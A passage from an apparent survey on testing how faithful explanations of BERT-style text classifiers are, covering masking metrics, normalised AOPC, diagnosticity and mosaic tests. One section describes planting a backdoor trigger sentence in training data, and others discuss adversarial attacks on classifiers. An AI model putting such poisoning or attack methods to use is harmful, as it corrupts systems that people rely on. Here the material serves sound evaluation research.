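| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

The Jaccard index divides the number of words the lists share by the number of distinct words across both lists. Here the result is 4/10, or 0.40, because "worried" and "alarmed" count as unrelated. Burger gives partial credit for each swapped pair according to how similar the two words' embeddings are, which raises the score to 0.64.

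Burger used this method to rescore attacks on explanations of DistilBERT classifiers. An attack succeeds if it lowers the similarity of the two explanations below a threshold. The table gives the success rates for a threshold of 50%, first with the original measure and then with the synonym-aware version.

| Measure | Gender-bias tweets | Medical symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 88% → 0% | 98% → 8% |
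| Spearman's footrule | 83% → 2% | 92% → 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, strongest emphasis on top words | 40% → 40% | 24% → 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, medium emphasis | 28% → 14% | 20% → 12% |
| Kendall's tau, as Burger defines it | 100% → 86% | 100% → 96% |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves in the ranking. With this measure or the Jaccard index, nearly all the apparent instability disappears when synonyms are counted as similar. Burger concludes that earlier findings of instability based on such measures should be treated with suspicion.

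The drop probably exaggerates how stable the explanations are. The attacks had searched for texts that scored badly on the original measures, and Burger only rescored the results, because repeating the search would have taken more than a month of computing. An attack aimed at the synonym-aware measures would probably succeed more often.

Burger also calls Kendall's tau poorly suited to this purpose, which would be a problem for adversarial sensitivity. But the formula in the paper counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas the usual Kendall's tau counts the pairs of words whose order reverses. In the patient's example, all seven positions differ, so Burger's formula gives a similarity of zero. If we match each word with its replacement and count pairs in the usual way, only 5 of the 21 pairs reverse, which gives a distance of 0.24. That seems a fair description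 of two lists that put mostly the same words in a similar order.

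## When the score reflects the classifier's robustness instead of the explanation

A stability test can penalise an explanation for a real change in the classifier's reasoning. Scores based on changing the top-ranked words also depend on the classifier, because they reflect how strongly it responds to altered text as well as which words the explanation picked. Even an accurate explanation gets a poor score if the classifier resists most changes. Almost any explanation scores well on a fragile classifier, because changing almost any words lowers its confidence.

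Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) accidentally produced an extreme case in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They gave a RoBERTa film-review classifier random output layers, and the resulting model apparently predicted the same class nearly every time. They then masked words, most important first, until the label changed. With every explanation method, and with a random ranking, they had to mask 99% or 100% of the words. An explanation that correctly gave every word a score of zero would have done no better.

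The score always depends partly on the classifier, because faithfulness is, as Shanklin and colleagues put it, a relation between an explanation and a model. This dependence becomes a problem when researchers compare scores from two classifiers and conclude that one is easier to explain.

### Toxic comments

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, using Integrated Gradients to explain both. Two of the datasets, Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments, are for detecting abusive comments, and another contains tweets about climate change. The F1 score measures how well the classifier performs, counting rare classes as much as common ones. Fidelity is one minus the average share of words masked before the label flips.

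| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never flipped, BERT | Never flipped, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| Wikipedia | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0% | 86.0% |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Climate | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5% | 14.0% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are almost equally good, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's label never changed on 86% of the comments, and each of those comments counts as zero fidelity.

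About 91% of the comments in this dataset are inoffensive. Deleting words from an inoffensive comment rarely makes it toxic, so a classifier should usually still label it "not toxic". BERT's label changed on 91% of the comments, which suggests that the model tends to label text made up mostly of placeholders as toxic. If so, its fidelity score is higher because of this error.

The scores depend heavily on the comments whose labels never flipped. These contribute zero, so RoBERTa's other 14% must have an average fidelity of 11.8/0.14, or about 84, which means their labels flipped after about 16% of the words were masked, on average. The same calculation for BERT gives 67%. RoBERTa therefore looks far better than BERT among comments whose labels changed. But these comments differ between the two classifiers, and RoBERTa's may include many toxic ones, where masking an insult should change the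 label. Each score also comes from only about 200 texts, so RoBERTa's 14% is about 28 comments.

Crothers and colleagues suggest calling this property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. That name seems better because it describes what the experiment measures without implying that a high value is good.

### What masking does inside the classifier

Crothers and colleagues measured how much masked texts differ from ordinary ones by comparing a dataset's average representation before and after masking. They represented each text as a list of 768 numbers, the output of each classifier's second-to-last layer averaged over all the tokens.

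The representations moved away from the originals on every dataset and became more alike, presumably because the texts increasingly consisted of the same placeholder. On SST-2, where the sampled texts averaged 12 tokens, masking two moved the representations well outside the original cluster. The Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens, so masking two or three made little difference. But BERT's label flipped only after an average of 70% of the tokens were masked, when the text was nothing like a normal comment.

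RoBERTa's representations of the Wikipedia comments moved less than BERT's, and Crothers and colleagues think this may be why RoBERTa's labels rarely flipped. The climate tweets don't fit this explanation so well. RoBERTa's representations again moved less than BERT's (0.34 compared with 0.46, with half the average number of tokens masked), yet its fidelity was higher. A shift also doesn't prove the classifier's response is arbitrary, because removing meaningful words should change a text's representation.

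Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give more direct evidence that a classifier's response to damaged text can determine an explanation's score. They wrapped a BERT classifier in a program that detects whether a text is intact, contains only an explanation's top words, or lacks those words. The program passes intact texts to the original classifier, but sets the probability of the original class to zero when the top words are missing.

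The wrapped classifier gave the same predictions and explanations for intact reviews, with an F1 of 92.4 before and after. These are the comprehensiveness scores on film reviews when the top 10% of tokens are removed:

| Explanation | Original classifier | Wrapped classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

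Random explanations of the wrapped classifier score much higher than LIME's explanations of the original one. The top words are essential to the wrapped classifier only when it reads damaged texts, where removing them changes its output, and the developer wants to know about intact texts. Nobody would build such a classifier by accident, but ordinary training can also produce large differences in how classifiers respond to masking, as it did with the toxic comments.

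### When masking amounts to an attack

Crothers and colleagues also point out that masking can work like an adversarial attack. BERT classified a news story beginning "venezuela prepares for chavez recall vote" as world news. An attack changed the label to "business" by replacing "vote" with "election". Masking "vote" had the same effect, although the story was still about Venezuelan politics.

"Vote" is one of 27 words and punctuation marks in the text, so the story contributes about 0.96 to fidelity, close to the maximum. A classifier that correctly kept the label "world" would have scored lower. Here, the attack and the masking test both reward a weakness in the classifier, its dependence on a single replaceable word.

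Fidelity also tends to be higher on texts that an attacker has altered. Crothers and colleagues tested four attacks on eight classifiers, and fidelity was higher on the altered texts in 29 of the 32 combinations. On SST-2, BERT's fidelity rose from 49.1 on ordinary texts to 87.9 on texts altered by TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for similar ones. RoBERTa's fidelity on the Wikipedia comments rose from 11.8 to 53.3.

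The explanation method was the same throughout. An attack usually changes as few words as possible, so the wrong label depends heavily on those words. Integrated Gradients ranks them highly, and masking them often restores the original label. The three exceptions all involved RoBERTa on the climate tweets, where fidelity was already 72.2. Crothers and colleagues suggest that this classifier already relied on a few words and that the attacks disrupted those words, spreading importance over the rest of the tweet.

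### Does adversarial training make a classifier easier to explain?

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a classifier's training data so that it learns to resist them. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT and RoBERTa this way and used LIME to explain 1,000 test texts from each dataset. They deleted up to ten of the words LIME ranked highest and calculated the AOPC, the average fall in the classifier's confidence, shown here in percentage points.

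| Classifier | IMDb | Film-review snippets | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, back-translation | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.01 | -1.09 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.45 | -1.01 |

Yoo and Qi conclude that adversarial training can make a classifier more interpretable and that RoBERTa might be less interpretable than BERT.

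The third row shows the effect of back-translation, which adds training texts that a program has translated into German and back into English. On the film-review snippets, it left BERT's accuracy almost unchanged (85.65%, compared with 85.40%) but cut the AOPC from 33.43 to 0.39. It is hard to believe that this drop means BERT's decisions became almost impossible to explain. A change in how BERT responded to deleted words, or a fault in the experiment, seems more likely.

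RoBERTa's scores are also suspiciously low. When Zhou and Shah removed LIME's top words, their RoBERTa classifier's confidence fell by 68 percentage points on a similar measure. The difference may come from Yoo and Qi's classifiers or from how they deleted words.

Their results also show that a classifier can become more robust to synonym swaps without becoming more robust to word deletion. Adversarial training cut the success rate of their synonym attack on BERT from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDb, yet BERT became slightly more sensitive to deletion. We therefore can't predict a classifier's AOPC from its resistance to attacks.

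Crothers and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale, training 32 classifiers, one for each combination of two models, four datasets and four attacks. The table gives fidelity on unaltered texts, and each range covers the four attacks used in training.

| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
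| Wikipedia | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |
| Climate | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity, but the effect seems to depend on the dataset. Fidelity rose in all 16 cases on the two sets of toxic comments, often by a lot, but changed by less than four points on the other two datasets. One possible reason is that half of each new training set consisted of attacked texts, which may have changed the class that the toxicity classifiers predict when most words are missing. They don't test this. Whatever the cause, a rise from 5.0 to 86.9 with the same explanation method is little evidence of the method's quality.

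### Random starting values

Zafar and colleagues compared four kinds of encoder, the pretrained part of a classifier that turns text into numbers. On IMDb, all four classifiers were 92% to 95% accurate, but perturbing the tokens SHAP ranked as most important flipped the label after 10% of the tokens with BERT and 19% with RoBERTa.

They also trained each classifier twice with different random starting values in its output layers. With BERT on SST-2, the two versions made the same prediction for 94% of the texts. For those texts, the average Jaccard index between the top quarters of the two explanations was only 0.63 for SHAP and 0.53 for Integrated Gradients.

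Crothers and colleagues cite this study as evidence that faithfulness scores vary with the starting values, but it compared the top words, not the scores. Two classifiers can also reach the same prediction using different words, and faithful explanations should then differ. Explanations that select whole sentences may be somewhat more consistent. In a follow-up, *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP picked exactly the same top quarter of sentences for both versions of BERT in 53% of IMDb reviews.

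Another of Zafar and colleagues' experiments shows more clearly how the classifier affects the score. They replaced a trained classifier's output layers with random ones and explained the result. These are the figures for BERT on a dataset of short biographies, where the task is to identify the person's profession from 28 options:

| | Trained | Random output layers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 3% |
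| Tokens masked before flip, SHAP | 15% | 9% |
| Tokens masked before flip, random ranking | 51% | 25% |
| SHAP divided by random | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Fewer masked tokens is better, so SHAP appears to explain the useless classifier more faithfully. But that classifier's label also flips much sooner when random words are masked. Dividing each classifier's SHAP score by its score for random masking reverses the ranking.

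Even a useless network computes something from its input, and an explanation can describe that computation accurately. This makes it less surprising that explanations of these "untrained" classifiers beat random rankings, a result that troubled Zafar and colleagues. The networks also kept the trained classifier's encoder. On SST-2, which has two classes of nearly equal size, BERT with random output layers was right only 21% of the time. To be wrong that often, it must have been separating positive from negative sentences and swapping the labels.

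### The noise test has the same problem

By definition, the minimum adversarial perturbation measures how robust a classifier is to changes in certain words. On SST-2, Yin and colleagues found that VaPGD's top words needed noise of 0.542 to change BERT's prediction and 3.420 to change the BiLSTM's. If these scores measured only the quality of the explanations, BERT's would be about six times better than the BiLSTM's.

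Much of this difference may come from the scale of the two classifiers' embeddings. If we doubled every number in a classifier's embeddings and halved the weights that multiply them, the classifier would make the same predictions, but flipping a label would take twice as much noise.

Dividing by the score of a random explanation removes this effect. In the linear case, the noise needed for a set of words $S$ is the margin $m$ divided by the gradient norm $\|w_S\|$. For a random set $R$ of the same size,

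$$\frac{\epsilon^*_S}{\epsilon^*_R} = \frac{m/\|w_S\|}{m/\|w_R\|} = \frac{\|w_R\|}{\|w_S\|}$$

The margin cancels out, and so does the scale of the embeddings. For real classifiers and averages over many texts, the cancellation is only approximate. The table applies this to VaPGD's published scores:

| Dataset | BERT, noise | BiLSTM, noise | BERT, divided by random | BiLSTM, divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
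| SST-2 | 0.542 | 3.420 | 0.635 | 0.634 |
| Yelp | 1.022 | 8.943 | 0.623 | 0.628 |
| AG News | 0.995 | 9.740 | 0.556 | 0.710 |

On SST-2 and Yelp, the apparent sixfold or greater advantage almost disappears. On AG News, VaPGD still does better with BERT, but the gap is far smaller than in the raw scores.

We can't tell from the ratio whether VaPGD explains BERT's decisions on AG News more faithfully. As with removal, a score close to random could mean either a poor explanation or a classifier that depends on every word about equally. To tell which, we also need the best score any explanation could get.

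### Normalising by what the classifier allows

An early attempt at normalisation used an empty text as the reference. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) studied passages that people had marked as the reason for a label. One of its datasets contained Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, and the classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .". This empty explanation got a nearly perfect sufficiency score because the classifier gave much the same answer with no words.

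Carton and colleagues therefore calculate the null difference, $p - p_0$, where $p$ is the classifier's confidence with the full text and $p_0$ its confidence in the same class with no text. Comprehensiveness becomes a share of this difference:

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x_{\setminus r})}{p(x) - p_0}$$

They limit the result to between 0 and 1 and rescale sufficiency similarly. The change greatly lowered the sufficiency of the "no attack" explanations. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopted the same normalisation, and Zhao and Aletras later used the same denominator in their soft scores.

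A weakness of the null difference is that removing all the text doesn't always lower confidence the most, as the worked example with "solemn" showed. It also doesn't measure how the classifier behaves when only part of the text is removed.

In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) mask words one at a time until none are left and average the fall in the classifier's output over all the steps. They then compare this average with the lowest and highest averages that any masking order could produce for the same text and classifier.

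They use four small models to show why this is necessary. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1, and an output of 1. The first two add up fixed contributions. The other two give 0.7 for one pair of inputs and 0.3 for the other, and differ in whether a pair needs only one of its inputs or both.

| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
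| Contributions of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.900 |
| Either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| Both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.650 | 0.925 |

For the first model, removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so its AOPC, the average of these drops, is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.90 for the second model. Both rankings are correct, and the second scores higher only because one input accounts for most of that model's output. An AOPC of 0.60 would be the best possible for the third model, mediocre for the first and impossible for the fourth, whose worst ranking scores 0.65.

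The normalised score is

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

so the best possible order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Edin and colleagues' version of sufficiency removes the least important words first, so there a lower score is better.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every word order, and even ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues estimate each limit with a search like Zhou and Shah's, which keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

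They tested eight explanation methods on twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDb and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first classifier but poor for the second.

The next table shows how closely rankings by ordinary and normalised AOPC agree, measured by Kendall's tau. A value of 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

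| Dataset | Ranking classifiers, comprehensiveness | Ranking classifiers, sufficiency | Ranking methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changes the ranking of the classifiers more than the ranking of the explanation methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The figures for SNLI and AG News are rough because only three of the classifiers were trained on each dataset.

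The method is slow. With five partial orders kept at each step, one text of 512 tokens takes about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor, so 1,000 such texts would take a week. On AG News, the method needed 1,000 partial orders to give stable limits, which means 200 times as many classifier runs for a text of the same length. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG News matter only in combination, but haven't confirmed this. The limits don't depend on the explanation, so a tester can reuse them for every explanation method.

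Normalisation also leaves large differences between classifiers. On Yelp, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDb. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may break the methods' assumptions, such as that words contribute independently.

Another possibility is that the search for the highest AOPC, which selects the sequence of masked texts that lowers confidence fastest, finds texts that the classifier handles oddly. Hase and colleagues found that random search could exploit such texts. If RoBERTa handles more texts oddly, its upper limit will be harder to reach for an explanation that doesn't exploit them. Normalised AOPC corrects for the range of possible scores, but it doesn't make the masked texts more natural.

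### Which comparisons remain valid

The safest comparison is between explanation methods applied to the same classifier and the same texts, because every method is then scored using a classifier with the same sensitivity to damaged text. Edin and colleagues found that normalisation mostly preserved the ranking of methods, but they tested only a limited number of models and datasets and don't rule out exceptions. Using the same classifier also doesn't correct for explanation methods that resemble the test.

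Raw scores from different classifiers are not comparable, even if the classifiers differ only in their random starting values. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that made such comparisons. One was Hase and colleagues' comparison of ordinary and retrained BERT classifiers, described earlier. Some of the differences in that study may reflect a change in the possible range of scores.

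Comparisons between groups of texts need the same caution, because the limits vary from text to text. A higher score on toxic comments than on inoffensive ones, or on attacked texts than on ordinary ones, doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful for those texts. Anyone reporting fidelity should also give the share of texts whose label never flipped and the score of a random ranking, both of which take little computation.

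Some questions about two classifiers can be answered by comparing responses within each one. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) considers pairs of models whose explanations name different top features, and it describes its requirement in two ways. One is that each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is to that feature. The other compares responses within each model, which should be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's.

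Suppose changing "dull" moves classifier A's output by 0.02 and B's by 0.10, while changing "plot" moves A's by 0.01 and B's by 0.30. A's explanation names "dull" and B's names "plot", and both explanations are correct. The pair fails the first version because B responds more strongly to both words, including "dull". It passes the second, which compares each classifier only with itself.

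## Whether the metrics agree, and how they can be checked

Even with the same classifier and the same text, two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues found such a case in the film-review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They used four methods to explain the output of a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, and ranked the explanations by two removal-based metrics:

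| Explanation | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision-flip fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME's explanation is the worst of the four by sufficiency but the best by decision-flip fraction. Similar conflicts appear across whole datasets. VaPGD had the best noise scores in Yin and colleagues' tests but did poorly on removal, and Manna and Sett's two combined rankings disagreed on four of 15 pairs of methods. We therefore need some way to check the metrics themselves.

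### Telling real explanations from random ones

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, which came up earlier with the soft scores. It is the probability that a metric $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, $u$ and $v$:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric scores $u$ as more faithful. It is hard to find pairs for which we already know which explanation is more faithful. Chan and colleagues took $u$ from a real explanation method and made $v$ by giving every word a random score between 0 and 1. Random scores have no connection with the classifier, so $u is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if the chance of being wrong about this is below 5% for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is within five percentage points of the true value.

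They built 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. The real explanations came from LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of gradients and Integrated Gradients. Three of the six metrics they tested are new here:

- The top-word flip is 1 if removing the highest-ranked word changes the label, and 0 otherwise.
- Removal correlation compares the importance scores with the falls in confidence from removing each word separately.
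- Monotonicity adds words from least to most important and correlates their scores with the probability reached at each step.

The table gives diagnosticity in per cent and the average number of times the classifier has to run to score one explanation.

| Metric | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDb | BERT, AG News | BERT, average | Convolutional network, average | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
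| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 75.9 | 75.8 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87.1 |
| Decision-flip fraction | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39.4 |
| Removal correlation | 65.5 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87.1 |
| Top-word flip | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest averages or close to it and are cheap to compute.

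Removing one word rarely changes the label, so both explanations usually score 0 on the top-word flip. Ties count as failures, so the metric's 8% doesn't mean that it favours random explanations. The decision-flip fraction has a milder form of this problem. If the classifier predicts the same class for an empty text as for the full one, the label may never flip, whichever words are removed first.

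These percentages vary between studies. Zhao and Aletras used different datasets and a different mix of explanation methods, and measured an average of only 0.394 for ordinary comprehensiveness.

One of Chan and colleagues' six sources of real explanations, which scores a word by the mean of the entries in its gradient, may also have been unsuitable for BERT. At BERT's word embeddings this mean is zero, as is the sum behind ferret's Integrated Gradients scores. If they took the gradients there, about a sixth of their BERT pairs compared one set of random scores with another. No metric could be expected to be right on more than half of those pairs, so comprehensiveness's 76.7% on all the BERT pairs would correspond to about 82% on the others.

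### Why beating random is a low bar

A random explanation of a film review often gives high scores to words like "the" and "of", while most real methods pick out at least some emotive words. A metric that counted the adjectives among an explanation's top words, without ever running the classifier, would therefore probably have high diagnosticity on film reviews. But it would measure something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

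Developers also usually have to choose between methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, which are harder to compare than LIME and a random explanation. A metric that fails on about a quarter of the easy comparisons may do much worse on the hard ones. Averaging over many texts helps if the errors are random, but Chan and colleagues also want to use these metrics to check single explanations in a working system, where averaging isn't possible.

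Sometimes randomly chosen tokens score better on a metric than the tokens an explanation method picks. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a classifier of security flaws in computer code that rated one program 100% likely to be vulnerable. Removing the 20% of tokens that the gradient ranked highest lowered this to 27.7%, and removing Integrated Gradients' top 20% lowered it to 27.6%, but removing a random 20% lowered it to 11.9%. They call this random dominance and think it probably happens because the damaged inputs are out-of-distribution. It was worse for images than for text.

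Chan and colleagues' experiment covers only removal-based metrics. They cite Yin and colleagues' noise and stability tests but don't measure their diagnosticity, although the same procedure would work for any metric. Yin and colleagues' averages give a rough indication of the noise test's diagnosticity. For BERT on SST-2, every real method needed less noise than random scores did, but gradient times input needed 0.814 and random scores 0.853. With averages this close, random scores may well need less noise than gradient times input on many individual texts. Manna and Sett's adversarial sensitivity would have lower diagnosticity with the plain gradient, which scored far below what random explanations would.

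### Does a metric only detect methods like itself?

The real explanations in the diagnosticity experiment included leave-one-out and LIME, which both measure the effects of removing words. Ju and colleagues would expect them to help removal-based metrics, because they argue that a good score may only show that an explanation method resembles the test. They made leave-one-out, Marg or HEDGE rank first by changing how the test modified the words.

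In their other results, the choice of formula mattered less than how the test modified the text. Besides AOPC, they used the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out scored 0.526 and Marg 0.588. When it replaced words with BERT's suggestions, Marg did better, scoring 0.617 to leave-one-out's 0.666. AOPC ranked the two methods the same way in both tests.

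HEDGE came last in all four of these comparisons, including the one that used AOPC with deletion, the metric HEDGE's developers had used to evaluate it. HEDGE may be less faithful, or it may score poorly because it works by padding the rest of the sentence, which is unlike both deletion and replacement. Both explanations fit the result equally well, and we can't separate them by comparing methods only on perturbation tests.

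I think the charge is right about comparisons but too strong as a general objection. Leave-one-out measures exactly how far the classifier's confidence falls when a word is deleted. That drop is a fact about the classifier, but it is only part of faithfulness. To find out whether a method is good at more than one kind of perturbation, we need a test whose answer doesn't come from deleting words.

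Human annotations are not a suitable check on these metrics. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced the questions with empty text, BERT still gave its original answer 64% of the time. Any annotator would mark the question as essential, but BERT apparently didn't need it for many of these answers.

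### Mosaics of positive and negative sentences

We can also build texts in which we know roughly where the evidence is. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) joins two or four sentences into a mosaic, half from a target class and half from other classes. It uses only sentences that the classifier labels correctly in isolation. A good explanation of the target class should give positive scores to words in the target sentences and negative scores to words elsewhere.

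Let $T^+$ and $T^-$ be the total sizes of the positive and negative scores in the target sentences, and $O^+$ and $O^-$ the totals for the other sentences. Mariotti and colleagues divide each sentence's total by its length so that long sentences don't dominate. The score is the share of importance that has the expected sign:

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{T^+ + O^-}{T^+ + T^- + O^+ + O^-}$$

Suppose the mosaic consists of "a warm, funny film" and "a dull, tired plot", and the target class is "positive". If the first sentence has 0.6 positive and 0.1 negative importance, and the second has 0.3 and 0.5, the score is (0.6 + 0.5)/1.5, or 0.73. Random importance scores would give about 0.5.

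With DistilBERT classifiers, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDb and 0.943 on tweets labelled with one of six emotions. LIME averaged 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. The other four methods, including gradient times input and DeepLIFT, scored about 0.5 on all three datasets. As a check, Mariotti and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network with random parameters, and its average fell from 0.91 to 0.51.

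These results partly answer Ju and colleagues. In Yin and colleagues' tests of BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness also ranked LIME and Integrated Gradients far above gradient times input and DeepLIFT, which were not much better than random. A mosaic test removes no words, so LIME's resemblance to a removal test can't explain its success on the mosaic test.

TextFocus can't evaluate unsigned methods. If every score is positive, the formula reduces to the target sentences' share of the total, which will usually be near one half however accurate the scores are. The gradient norm is unsigned, so TextFocus can't be used to check whether its good results on the noise test are deserved. Mariotti and colleagues included a signed gradient, but they averaged its entries for each token. In DistilBERT, as in BERT, that average is zero at the word embeddings, so the signed gradient's score of about 0.5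 may not reflect how gradients perform in general.

The test is also coarse, because an explanation can score well by picking the right sentence even if it picks the wrong word in it. Mariotti and colleagues acknowledge that a negative review may contain some praise, and a faithful explanation would score lower for reporting it. The mosaics also differ from the single reviews and tweets that the classifiers were trained on. Swapping the order of the sentences made no significant difference to the results, which is reassuring but doesn't show that the classifiers process a mosaic like an ordinary text.

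### Planting a cause

He and colleagues know more precisely where the evidence is because they planted it in the training data. They gave a BiLSTM film-review classifier a backdoor by adding "I have watched this movie last year." to the end of some training reviews and labelling those reviews with a fixed class. After training, the sentence triggered that class 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 89%.

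They then run two tests that follow a trend instead of scoring a single text:

1. They save copies of the classifier while it is learning the backdoor. For each copy, they record the probability of the planted class and the share of the trigger's words among an explanation's top words.
2. They take the finished classifier and insert between 10% and 100% of the trigger, recording the same two quantities each time.

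In both cases, the score is the correlation between the two quantities, so an explanation scores well if it gives the trigger more weight as the classifier becomes more dependent on it. The third test uses no trigger and checks whether an explanation's top words change most during the parts of training when the classifier's error changes most.

On the film reviews, Integrated Gradients had the highest average correlation across the three tests, at 0.82, followed by SmoothGrad at 0.75. DeepLIFT averaged 0.50. On the ordinary removal test, the best methods were Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of SHAP, so only Integrated Gradients did very well on both measures.

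The main advantage of the trend tests is that they keep the inputs close to the training data. However, a correlation ignores the size of the response. An explanation whose coverage of the trigger rises from 1% to 5% in step with the probability gets a perfect score, even though it misses nearly all of the planted cause. The classifier may also need only "last year" to recognise the trigger, in which case a faithful explanation would ignore the trigger's other words.

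The three tests don't always agree. In He and colleagues' illustrations with image classifiers, the gradient had a correlation of 0.979 on the first test and -0.880 on the second. The third test has no known answer to check against. It assumes that explanations should stabilize when the error does, but a network can change which words it uses without making more or fewer mistakes.

### Explaining a classifier that learned nothing

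In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing for an explanation to find. The classifiers performed at about chance level, and Kamp and colleagues therefore expected an unbiased explanation method to pick each position as the most important equally often.

On sequences of punctuation marks, the gradient's top-ranked positions for BERT were far from evenly distributed. Their distribution was 0.44 from uniform on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for the other five methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores did not reflect this unevenness, lying between -0.07 and 0.01 for both classifiers and all six methods.

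Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two metrics can't detect such biases when a classifier has failed to learn its task. This finding is narrow, because removing a token from these inputs barely changes the output. Every explanation therefore scores near zero, which is correct, since no token matters much, but the scores can't separate good explanations from bad ones. Kamp and colleagues suggest using scores near zero as a check on the classifier instead.

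The gradient's preference may also not be an error. A network trained on random labels can still respond slightly more to some positions than to others because of its earlier training or random starting values, and the gradient may accurately reflect this. Kamp and colleagues recognise that their comparison with a uniform distribution mixes the biases of the classifier with those of the explanation method. To separate the two, they measured how far each method was from the other five on the same classifier.

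In all six combinations of dataset and classifier, the method that disagreed most with the others about position was also the furthest from uniform. The paper takes this as a sign that an outlying explanation is more likely to be wrong. But if most methods are fairly close to uniform, the method furthest from them will usually be the furthest from uniform too, so the result is partly a mathematical consequence of that closeness.

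### Same answer, different reasons

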